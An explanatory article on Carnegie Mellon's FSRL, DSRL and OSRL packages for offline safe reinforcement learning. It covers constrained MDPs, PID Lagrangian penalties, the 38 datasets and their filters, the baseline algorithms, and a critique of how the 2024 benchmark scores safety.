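# FSRL, DSRL and OSRL: Carnegie Mellon's datasets and software for offline safe reinforcement learning

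## What the three packages add to Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

FSRL, DSRL and OSRL are open-source software packages for research on offline safe reinforcement learning. In this field, researchers use recordings to train a program that cannot practise, so that its decisions earn a reward and stay within a safety limit. A group at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind released the packages together in June 2023. FSRL trains the programs that produce the recordings, DSRL distributes the recordings as 38 datasets, and OSRL holds algorithms that learn from them. Before this release, researchers on safe reinforcement learning had mostly shared simulators, including OpenAI's Safety Gym, one of the most popular.

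### Reward, cost and the limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical exercise, the Goal task. A simulated robot drives across a floor to a marked spot, which moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it. Some patches of floor are hazards. At every time step, a rule called the policy uses the robot's sensor readings to select an action, such as a turn or a push forward. After each action, the simulator returns a reward for progress on the task and a cost for being in a hazard. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, normally by trial and error, to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning must also keep the total cost under a limit.

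Keeping reward and cost as separate numbers spares the designer from having to choose a penalty to subtract from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) point out that a designer can't check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. The robot learns to cut through hazards if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving can be the best policy. In the constrained version, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Methods that adjust the weight on cost in this way are called Lagrangian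 methods, and all three packages rely on them somewhere.

The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a separate cost function. A trajectory, τ, is the record of one episode: its states, actions, rewards and costs. The sum of its rewards is the reward return R(τ), and the sum of its costs is the cost return C(τ). Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the journal paper on the three packages, state the objective as finding a policy π that will

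maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and κ is the cost threshold, a number that a person picks.

The constraint limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed κ. Suppose each step inside a hazard costs 1 and κ is 20. A policy that spends 40 steps in hazards in half of its episodes, and none in the other half, satisfies the constraint exactly. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a cap on the probability that the cost exceeds some level and a separate limit for every state. The Carnegie Mellon suite uses the average, so a "safe" policy in its results may still have some very bad episodes.

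A more basic objection is that someone has to write the cost function. If it leaves out a kind of harm, the policy can satisfy the constraint and still do that harm, so critics have argued that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can be learned from people's judgments. They also conjecture, plausibly, that costs transfer better between tasks. "Do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. The suite does not help settle the dispute, because its costs are predefined in the simulators.

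### Learning from recordings only

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and some of them can hurt people. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training, with people standing nearby. Training in a simulator avoids this danger, but simulators model some things poorly, especially human behaviour, and it isn't safe to let a half-trained car try unfamiliar manoeuvres on real roads. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, produced by unknown policies, and never acts during training. The recordings may include collisions that happened when the data was collected, but training the new policy causes no more.

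Learning only from recordings creates a problem called distributional shift. Many offline algorithms estimate how much reward and cost will follow each action in each state. Suppose the robot passes a certain hazard on the left in every recording. The algorithms then have evidence about the left-hand route but can only extrapolate for the right-hand one, and their estimate may be far too optimistic. Training makes this worse because it steers the policy towards the actions with the best estimates, some of which rank highly because of errors. A robot that learned by acting would try the right-hand route, hit the hazard and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. Once the finished policy is in use, a single unfamiliar action can also carry the robot into states that the recordings cover even less, where its next choice depends on even less reliable estimates.

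The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits how far it can improve on the recordings. A cost threshold complicates this trade-off because overestimating a policy's reward wastes some effort, but underestimating its cost can make it look safe when it actually breaks the limit.

### Who built the suite

Eight of the eleven authors worked at Carnegie Mellon, where Ding Zhao heads the Safe AI Lab, and three at Google DeepMind. Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo contributed equally as first authors. Liu, Guo and colleagues posted the preprint in June 2023, and the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* published the paper in July 2024. Google DeepMind supported the work with an unrestricted grant, and the US National Science Foundation also funded it with a grant.

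FSRL (Fast Safe RL) contains seven algorithms that learn by acting in a simulator, and the group used them to generate the datasets. DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL) downloads the datasets and connects each to its simulator. OSRL (Offline Safe RL) implements seven baseline methods for learning from the data. FSRL uses the permissive MIT License, and the code for DSRL and OSRL uses the Apache 2.0 license. The datasets are under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, so anyone may reuse and alter them if they give credit.

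### Simulators without data, and data without costs

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. It has 18 benchmark environments, which combine three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks and two levels of difficulty, plus nine environments for debugging. Each episode has a new random layout, so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing a path. OpenAI also published code for several algorithms and was surprised to find that simple Lagrangian methods did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that had beaten them in earlier work.

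This design assumes that the agent learns by acting. One of the three measures that Ray and colleagues recommend is the average cost over all of training, which reflects how much harm the agent does while it learns. An offline learner doesn't act during training, so its figure is always zero, and only the finished policy's behavior is left to measure.

Safety Gym quickly became outdated because it reached its physics engine through a software layer called mujoco-py, which received no updates after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium, from Peking University, replaced it. Ji and colleagues connected the tasks directly to the physics engine MuJoCo, added robots and tasks, and extended the collection to camera input and multiple agents. They published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that also learn by acting, which they tested across 54 environments.

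Many researchers use D4RL, a collection of datasets from 2020, as their standard test for offline learning. Its recordings include rewards but no costs, so an algorithm trained on them cannot learn a safety limit from them. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the resources for safe reinforcement learning and listed four families of simulators and three sources of algorithm code, but no recorded data. Three of its authors, Zuxin Liu, Zhepeng Cen and Ding Zhao, later built the suite.

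DSRL fills that gap by copying D4RL's programming interface, so that existing offline code needs little change, and adding a field to each dataset for the cost at every step. The recordings come from three existing simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. DSRL could use Safety-Gymnasium in June 2023 because the simulator's code had been public since January, several months before Safety-Gymnasium's paper.

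The packages therefore depend on the simulators and cannot replace them. An algorithm can train on DSRL's files alone, but checking whether the resulting policy is safe requires running it, so DSRL's standard installation includes Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. The simulator also has to match the recordings. Ji and colleagues changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots because the Safety Gym versions oscillated too much. Data recorded with the old robots would differ slightly from the behavior of the new ones, and a similar change in future could create the same mismatch with DSRL's data.

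### Was there really no public data?

Liu and colleagues wrote in the preprint that there were "no public safe RL datasets and algorithm libraries" for comparing offline methods, and repeated this almost word for word in the journal version. The claim is too strong given OmniSafe, a large library from the Peking University team that made Safety-Gymnasium.

The part of the claim about algorithms was already wrong in June 2023. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from May that year, listed four offline algorithms, two of which, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE, are also in OSRL. Liu and colleagues knew of this work, since the journal version of their paper cites it among benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

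The half of the statement about data is harder to settle. The source code of OmniSafe (2023) has download links for ten datasets with costs, not counting two small test files. They cover four tasks: two in which a robot earns reward by circling and incurs a cost for leaving a permitted zone, one in which it runs across a map, and one in which a four-legged robot has to keep its speed down. The file has a 2023 copyright notice but gives no date for the links, so they may have come before or after the Carnegie Mellon release. The statement needed at least a qualification by the time of the journal paper. Elsewhere in that paper, Liu and colleagues call public datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning "notably scarce", which is fair.

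OmniSafe mostly leaves users to make their own recordings. In the guide in OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms*, they train one agent that ignores cost and one that respects it, record 500,000 steps from each, and mix the two. The team's own benchmark covers the two circling tasks, each with three mixtures that differ in their share of safe trajectories. None of the four algorithms met the cost limit of 25 on any mixture, and average costs ran from about 41 to about 151. Costs tended to fall as the share of safe trajectories grew, though on one task COptiDICE did worst with the safest mixture. Offline safe learning was far from solved, and two tasks are too few to show which methods fail where. This is the better argument for the Carnegie Mellon suite, which has nearly four times as many datasets, from three simulators, and a wider range of methods. For example, OSRL includes Constraints Penalized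 Q-learning, which is unticked on the list of offline algorithms in a copy of OmniSafe's project page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

OmniSafe, however, has about 30 algorithms that learn by acting in an environment, while FSRL has seven. A researcher who wants to train a policy in a simulator therefore has little reason to prefer FSRL, unless they want to extend DSRL's data.

None of these projects shows much recent development. OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and expects no updates, according to the copy of its project page at Ecosyste.ms. RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*, with figures from February 2025, put the last change to Safety-Gymnasium nine months earlier. SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment* put the last change to OmniSafe about a year before May 2026. Liu and colleagues promised regular maintenance and further datasets, but in August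 2026 DSRL still offered the original 38. The packages also depend on Bullet-Safety-Gym, which is a weakness because its developer has archived it too. Its project page, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, refers users to Safety-Gymnasium instead.

| | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium with SafePO | OmniSafe | FSRL, DSRL and OSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 18, plus 9 for debugging | Safety Gym's tasks and many more; 54 tested | Uses Safety-Gymnasium | Uses Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive |
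| Recorded data | None | None | 10 datasets, 4 tasks | 38 datasets, 38 tasks |
| Online algorithms | 5 | 16 | About 30 | 7 |
| Offline algorithms | None | None | 4 | 7 |
| Maintenance | Archived | Last change about May 2024 (as of February 2025) | Last change about May 2025 (as of May 2026) | Available; no datasets added by August 2026 |

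## How the data are collected, stored and altered

Most of DSRL's data come from policies that the group trained in simulators with FSRL. The training methods the group used and the trajectories it kept determine what an offline algorithm can learn from the data.

### FSRL and its seven algorithms

FSRL builds on Tianshou, a general reinforcement learning library that began at Tsinghua University. According to FSRL's *Get Started*, the developers reuse Tianshou's code for running simulators and storing experience, and most of its neural networks. They modified the parts that define policies, run the training, collect data and log results, because these have to handle a cost as well as a reward. They also added ready-made agents with small networks, because they found that a few layers are enough for most existing safety tasks.

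Four of the seven algorithms in FSRL add a Lagrangian penalty to a standard method (PPO, TRPO, DDPG or SAC). The other three build the limit into their policy updates. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which did poorly in OpenAI's tests, makes only small changes to the policy, choosing ones it predicts will keep the policy within the limit. FOCOPS first works out the best permitted policy in the abstract, then moves the neural network towards it, which takes simpler calculations. CVPO, an earlier algorithm from Zhao's lab, finds a distribution of safe and rewarding actions and trains the network to match it.

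CPO, FOCOPS and the PPO and TRPO versions are on-policy, meaning they learn only from episodes the current policy has just produced. CVPO and the DDPG and SAC versions are off-policy, meaning they also reuse experience from earlier in training, so they can train with fewer simulator steps.

FSRL's developers claim in its documentation that most of the algorithms solve CarRun, a simple Bullet-Safety-Gym task, in 2 minutes on four processors, and CarCircle, a harder one, in 10. They also claim that their version of CVPO trains five times as fast as the original code. They blame OpenAI's code and settings for CPO's failure to meet the cost limit in OpenAI's experiments, and report that their own version of CPO is safe on most tasks. If they are right, papers that reused OpenAI's code have underrated CPO. Their evidence is a set of training curves in FSRL's *Benchmarks*, averaged over three random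 seeds. These runs use Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium rather than the original Safety Gym, so the results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

Anyone who wants to run FSRL now has to find a compatible version of Tianshou, though this matters only to people who want to record new data. The installation instructions require Python 3.8 or later but don't specify a Tianshou version. It is almost certainly older than 1.0.0, and 0.5.0 is the best guess because FSRL uses a simulator interface called Gymnasium, and Tianshou's *Releases* lists Gymnasium support as the main change in 0.5.0. FSRL's only numbered release dates from 14 June 2023, according to Safety CLI's *Fast-safe-rl*, an entry in a security company's index of Python packages. In 1.0.0, Tianshou's developers dropped all Python versions below 3.11, removed some training functions and changed the format of training results.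 They later redesigned the library for Tianshou 2, which they warn is incompatible with earlier versions.

### How the penalty on cost rises and falls

The Lagrangian algorithms train the policy to maximize reward minus the Lagrange multiplier λ times cost. Under the traditional rule, λ rises or falls a little after each round of training, depending on whether the cost exceeds κ. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this rule makes the cost oscillate and overshoot. λ builds up slowly when a policy becomes dangerous, then keeps growing until the cost no longer exceeds κ, by which time λ may be far too high.

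Engineers have the same trouble with heaters and cruise control, and often solve it with a PID controller. Such a controller combines three terms: the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the change in the error (derivative). The traditional rule for λ has only the integral term, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the other two. With the default settings in FSRL, the update is

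e = C − κ

I = max(0, I_old + e)

d = max(0, e − e_old)

λ = max(0, 0.05e + 0.0005I + 0.1d)

where C is the average cost return of the latest episodes, and I_old and e_old are the values from the previous round, both zero at the start. FSRL also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. A large λ therefore shifts the balance from reward to cost without making the training steps bigger. The last column below gives the share of the total weight that falls on cost, which is λ/(1 + λ), for a threshold of 20.

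| Round | Average cost C | e | I | d | λ | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 6.02 | 86% |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 1.54 | 61% |
| 3 | 15 | −5 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 75 | 15 | 2.04 | 67% |

In round 2 the policy is still well over the limit, but λ drops because the cost has stopped rising. In round 4 the cost is lower than in round 2, yet λ is higher because the cost has just doubled. The integral term contributes less than 0.04 in every round. It matters over longer periods because, when the cost stays exactly at the limit, the other two terms are zero and only the integral can maintain a penalty. Holding λ at 1 this way takes an accumulated excess of 2,000, such as 100 rounds at 20 over the limit.

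DDPG and SAC could in principle update λ from the same stored experience that they use to train the policy, but FSRL's developers report that this tends to work badly. The likely reason is that old episodes show how dangerous earlier policies were. If a robot has just learned to avoid hazards, a store full of past collisions would still push λ up. FSRL therefore updates λ from newly collected episodes only, while the policy keeps learning from old and new data. The developers call this combination "off-on-policy".

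### From training runs to datasets

A dataset made by one well-trained policy would contain much the same behaviour in every episode. To get more variety, Liu and colleagues trained several algorithms on each task and gradually raised or lowered the cost threshold during training. The lower the threshold, the more cautiously the policy drives. Liu and colleagues call the resulting policies experts, but FSRL's storage code records trajectories during training, so the data can also include trajectories from half-trained policies.

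They also kept the policies from becoming too predictable. Each policy draws its actions at random from a bell curve centered on the most likely action, and training normally narrows this curve. A policy with a very narrow curve rarely produces new actions and may fail to adapt when the threshold changes. Liu and colleagues therefore set a minimum standard deviation of e⁻², or about 0.14, for actions that typically range from −1 to 1.

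They then pooled the trajectories for each task and thinned them with a density filter. The filter works on the cost-reward plot, in which each trajectory is one point, with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its reward return on the vertical axis. The code in FSRL shows how such a filter works during collection, when it also stops the computer's memory from filling up:

1. Training adds trajectories to a store until there are twice as many as the researcher wants to keep.
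2. The filter lays a grid over the plot. To keep 1,000 trajectories, it uses 32 columns and 32 rows.
3. It keeps one trajectory from every cell that has any.
4. If it needs more, it repeatedly picks a cell at random and takes another trajectory from it, until it has enough.

In the last step, each draw is as likely to pick a cell with five trajectories as one with 500, so crowded regions lose the most. The remaining trajectories cover the plot fairly evenly, but they no longer show how often any policy behaved in a given way. The filter is almost sure to keep a fluke that is alone in its cell, while it discards many ordinary episodes. It uses only each trajectory's total reward and total cost, which can be the same for two robots that take quite different routes. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the discarded trajectories may not be redundant.

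The datasets probably also leave out the episodes with the highest costs. FSRL lets researchers reject trajectories whose returns fall outside a chosen range, and the maximum cost returns that Liu and colleagues list for the 38 datasets are all round figures, such as 100, 150 and 250, which suggests that they set a ceiling for each task.

The nine MetaDrive datasets seem to come from variations on one hand-written rule rather than from a mixture of trained policies, so they may contain fewer kinds of behaviour than the robot data. Liu and colleagues write that they controlled the recorded car with the Intelligent Driver Model and varied its aggressiveness. This model sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front.

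### The 38 tasks

| Simulator and task | Reward | Cost | Tasks | Maximum steps per episode | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium: Goal | Reaching a marked spot | Hazards | 4 | 1,000 | 11,240 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Button | Pressing the correct button | Hazards and wrong buttons | 4 | 1,000 | 11,967 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Push | Pushing a box to a spot | Hazards | 4 | 1,000 | 12,899 |
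| Safety-Gymnasium: Circle | Circling | Leaving the permitted zone | 4 | 500 | 4,204 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Velocity | Moving forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 5 | 1,000 | 11,399 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: Run | Running down a track | Leaving the track or speeding | 4 | 100–200 | 5,397 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: Circle | Circling | Leaving the permitted zone | 4 | 200–500 | 9,987 |
| MetaDrive | Driving along a route | Collisions, leaving the road, speeding | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
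| Total | | | 38 | | 76,093 |

The 16 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium combine four task types (Goal, Button, Push and Circle) with two robots (Point and Car) and two difficulty levels. The five velocity tasks use walking, hopping and swimming robots. Bullet-Safety-Gym has a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", and MetaDrive combines three road types with three traffic densities. The datasets range from 651 trajectories for Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarRun to 5,728 for its AntCircle.

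The summary table in Liu and colleagues' paper lists 14,498 trajectories for Bullet-Safety-Gym, but the figures for the eight tasks add up to 15,384. The difference of 886 equals the size of the BallCircle dataset, so the summary probably omits it by mistake. The paper's overall figure of more than 75,000 trajectories is correct either way.

### Lucky trajectories

For the Bullet-Safety-Gym and velocity tasks, the upper edge of the cost-reward plot rises from left to right because the best high-cost trajectories earn more reward than the best low-cost ones. These tasks start in nearly the same way each time, so a trajectory's position on the plot is a good indication of the policy that produced it.

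Goal, Button and Push are different because the simulator rearranges the floor at random for each episode. For example, a reckless policy that always drives straight at the goal might run into hazards in nine layouts out of ten, at a cost of 50 per episode. In the tenth, the path is clear, and the policy earns the same reward at no cost. Its average cost is 45, but the tenth recording looks as if it came from a safe policy. Liu and colleagues call such starts "lucky", and they find no clear upward trend in the plots for these tasks.

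The trade-off between reward and cost still exists in these tasks and is visible in the experts' training curves, which average each policy over several episodes. The datasets, though, give a learner only single episodes. A learner that treats high reward at zero cost as achievable in any layout will aim for results that are impossible in most layouts. The density filter probably makes this worse, since lucky episodes are rare and tend to fall in sparsely populated cells.

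### What a DSRL file contains

A researcher loads a dataset through the simulator for the same task. DSRL downloads the file the first time and returns it as a set of arrays:

```python
import gymnasium as gym
import dsrl

env = gym.make("OfflineCarCircle-v0")
data = env.get_dataset()
step_costs = data["costs"]
```

There are seven arrays, and each has one row per time step:

- `observations`: the sensor readings before the action
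- `actions`: the action taken
- `next_observations`: the sensor readings after it
- `rewards` and `costs`: one number each
- `terminals`: true if the episode ended for a reason such as the robot falling over
- `timeouts`: true if the episode reached its maximum length

This CarCircle task comes from Bullet-Safety-Gym. Each observation has eight numbers and each action has two, and 1,450 trajectories of at most 300 steps give up to 435,000 rows. The file stores the trajectories end to end, so a program has to use the last two arrays, `terminals` and `timeouts`, to find where each one stops before it can add up R(τ) and C(τ). Keeping these arrays separate also helps algorithms that estimate future reward and cost, because a robot that has fallen over will earn nothing more, while one that ran out of time could have continued.

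### Filters that make the data harder

Real-world recordings may be scarce, one-sided or wrong. DSRL has three filters that imitate these faults, and researchers can combine them. The ten invented trajectories below show what each filter does. The cost threshold is 20, so only A, B and C are safe.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost return | 0 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 100 |
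| Reward return | 10 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 35 |

The **density filter** removes trajectories to test how an algorithm copes with less data. Suppose it has to keep four of the ten, and divides the plot into quarters at a cost of 50 and a reward of 50. A, B and D fall in one quarter, C and E in another, F and J in a third, and G, H and I in the last. Keeping one from each might leave B, E, F and H. These are still well spread, but C, the best safe trajectory, is gone, and the best remaining safe one earns a reward of 30 instead of 60.

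In **partial discarding**, the researcher marks out a rectangle on the plot and removes every trajectory inside it. Liu and colleagues use this to make two kinds of dataset. For a "tempting" dataset, they remove trajectories with low cost and high reward (C and E). Every remaining trajectory with a reward above 40 then has a cost of at least 70, so an algorithm that pursues reward will be drawn towards unsafe behaviour. For a "low-reward" dataset, they remove trajectories with high cost and high reward (G, H and I). The remaining high-cost trajectories, F and J, have low rewards, so the data give an algorithm no reason to take risks. A researcher can also remove every trajectory within a range of costs. Without A, B and C, for example, an algorithm would have to meet the cost threshold of 20 without an example of a trajectory that does so.

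**Outliers.** This filter relabels a chosen percentage of the high-cost trajectories with a false cost return below the threshold and a false, high reward return. It might relabel J, the most dangerous trajectory of the ten, with a cost of 10 and a reward of 95. An algorithm that imitates only safe trajectories would then copy J as well. Liu and colleagues also call these outliers "lucky", but they are worse than the lucky episodes in Goal, Button and Push, where the path really was clear and the sensor readings show it. A relabelled trajectory pairs sensor readings from a dangerous drive with the score of a safe one. The error is also extreme, since a faulty collision sensor, for example, would lower the recorded cost but not raise the reward.

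The same settings always produce the same filtered dataset, so different teams can test their algorithms on identical data. Liu and colleagues say the filters turn the collection into hundreds of distinct datasets, but these are all altered copies of the same 38. The filters cannot add situations that the original policies never encountered.

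## The OSRL algorithms and how they scored

The seven methods in OSRL differ mainly in how they handle unsafe trajectories. Of the ten invented trajectories above, C is the best one under the cost threshold of 20, with a cost of 15 and a reward of 60. Trajectory I has a higher reward of 90, but its cost is 80. A good learner should end up as safe as C, but parts of trajectory I may still be worth copying, such as a fast stretch with no hazards nearby.

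### Copying recorded actions: BC-All, BC-Safe and CDT

BC-All and BC-Safe use behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from recordings. A neural network takes the sensor readings from one time step and outputs an action, and training moves this output towards the recorded action. BC-All copies all ten trajectories equally, so the threshold has no effect on it. BC-Safe drops every trajectory whose cost exceeds the threshold and copies only A, B and C. It ignores reward, so it copies A, which has a reward of 10, as closely as C. The project page, *OSRL*, also lists BC-Frontier, which copies high-reward trajectories, but the 2024 results don't include it.

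The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) comes from the same lab. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate both safe and unsafe trajectories. They label each time step with the reward and cost still to come. The first step of I has a reward label of 90 and a cost label of 80. If the robot has incurred a cost of 30 by the middle of the episode, the cost label there is 50. The network learns to predict the next action from the recent labels, sensor readings and actions.

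To use the trained policy, a person sets a target reward and cost, such as 60 and 20. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost the robot just received, so one step in a hazard lowers the cost target to 19. The same network can therefore be used with many cost thresholds, whereas BC-Safe and the four methods below need retraining for each.

The target may be impossible, since none of the ten trajectories earns a reward of 80 at a cost of 20 or less. The network might then choose actions that raise the reward but break the cost limit. Liu and colleagues therefore add relabelled copies of trajectories to the data. For this target, they would copy C, the best trajectory within the limit, with labels that start at 80 and 20. The network then learns to act as in C when the requested reward is too high for the cost limit.

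On five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, CDT's cost averaged 0.72 times the limit. The average was 1.54 times the limit without the relabelled copies, and 4.55 times when the network output a single action at each step instead of a probability distribution.

### Estimating what follows: BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ

BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ cut the trajectories into single steps. A network called a critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and another critic does the same for cost. For a recorded step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training moves the reward estimate Q(s, a) towards

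r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. In this way a policy can combine a fast stretch of I with the careful ending of C, even though no recording contains both.

The danger is again distributional shift, since a′ may not appear in the recordings. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents at the same time on the same data, which only one of them collected. The other did much worse because its critic gave unrealistic values to unfamiliar actions.

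Their remedy, BCQ, trains a model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts the proposals slightly, and the critic picks the best. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues consider this too restrictive in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019). Suppose the recorded drivers pass a hazard on the right 95% of the time and on the left 5%. A policy that has to match these proportions will mostly go right, even if left is better. Their BEAR method lets a policy use any reasonably common recorded action with any frequency, so it could always go left.

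BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost critic and the PID Lagrangian penalty from FSRL. They have no new episodes in which to measure cost, so they have to adjust the penalty using the critic's estimates.

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such combinations can contradict themselves. If many recordings are unsafe, a policy that stays close to them will be unsafe too. Training on safe recordings alone avoids the conflict but throws away useful parts of trajectories like I. Their method, CPQ, instead treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous:

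1. A model of the recorded behaviour flags actions that are unlikely under the data.
2. Training pushes the estimated cost of these actions above the limit.
3. When the reward critic looks ahead, it counts the future reward as zero if the estimated cost of the next action is over the limit.
4. The policy maximizes reward, with the same zero for any action whose estimated cost is too high.

Zero is only a pessimistic value if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume.

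### Reweighting the data: COptiDICE

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives each recorded step a weight. The weight is how often the new policy would be in that state and take that action, divided by how often this happens in the data. A harmless, rewarding step from I might get a weight of 3, and a step that leads into a hazard might get 0.

The average of the recorded costs, each multiplied by its weight, estimates the new policy's cost without running it. COptiDICE looks for weights that give high reward, keep the estimated cost under the limit and keep the policy fairly close to the data. Because the estimate may be too low, it uses a higher one that puts extra emphasis on costly steps. The final policy favours the actions with large weights.

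### How the benchmark scores a policy

Liu and colleagues use two measures in the 2024 paper:

normalized reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalized cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

R_π and C_π are the policy's reward return and cost return, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward returns for the task. *DSRL* stores r_min and r_max as fixed values, so filtering a dataset doesn't change the scale. ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when κ is zero, and it is zero otherwise. If reward returns range from 100 to 500 and the threshold κ is 20, a policy with a reward return of 400 and a cost return of 30 has a normalized reward of 0.75 and a normalized cost of 1.5.

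A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. The highest reward often comes from an unsafe trajectory, so even the best possible safe policy may have a normalized reward well below 1. A negative normalized reward means the policy earned less than the task's reference minimum.

Liu and colleagues test every method on each task at three thresholds: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. They use three random seeds per threshold and run each policy for 20 episodes, then average the normalized scores over all 180 episodes for each method and task. They use the policy from the end of training rather than the best one from during training.

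This average can hide a broken limit:

| Threshold | Cost return | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.97 |

The policy in this example counts as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by half.

In the published results, BC-All counts as safe on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks even though its cost return exceeds the threshold of 20. BC-All doesn't use the threshold, so its cost return should be about the same at all three thresholds, and it passes with any cost return up to 34. Its normalized costs of 0.95 on PointGoal1, 0.91 on PointPush2 and 0.90 on CarPush2 correspond to cost returns of about 33, 31 and 31.

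The averaging gives strict thresholds more weight, since 10 units of excess cost add 0.5 to the score at a threshold of 20 but only 0.125 at 80. A reader still can't tell from the average which thresholds a policy met.

Liu and colleagues say the standard deviations in their results cover all 180 episodes, but this can't be true of all of them. For BEAR-Lag on BallRun, they report a normalized cost of 5.03 with a standard deviation of 0.00. If that covered all 180 episodes, the cost returns would have to be about 50, 101 and 201 at the three thresholds. A BallRun episode has only 100 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, so its cost return can't exceed 100.

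### The 2024 results

These scores are the baseline for later methods. For example, *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on all 38 tasks. The table gives each method's average normalized reward, its average normalized cost, and the number of tasks on which its normalized cost was at most 1.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Safe tasks, of 38 |
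|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

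BC-Safe is the safest method by a wide margin, although it only copies safe recordings. But it fails badly on a few tasks, such as CarCircle2 in Safety-Gymnasium, where its cost is 3.38 times the limit. Small copying errors can lead a robot into states that the safe recordings don't cover.

Liu and colleagues write that CDT, their own method, generally earns higher rewards while staying safe, and that it outperforms BC-Safe on most tasks. CDT does generally earn higher rewards, but it breaks the limit on 17 of the 38 tasks, and BC-Safe stays within the limit on 13 of those 17.

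Whether CDT wins on most tasks depends on how one ranks a safe policy with low reward against a higher-reward policy that exceeds the cost limit. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues rank any safe policy above any unsafe one, then compare safe policies by reward and unsafe ones by cost. By that rule, CDT beats BC-Safe on 20 tasks, a narrow majority, loses on 17 and ties on one. Nine of CDT's 17 failures are small, with costs between 1.05 and 1.34 times the limit.

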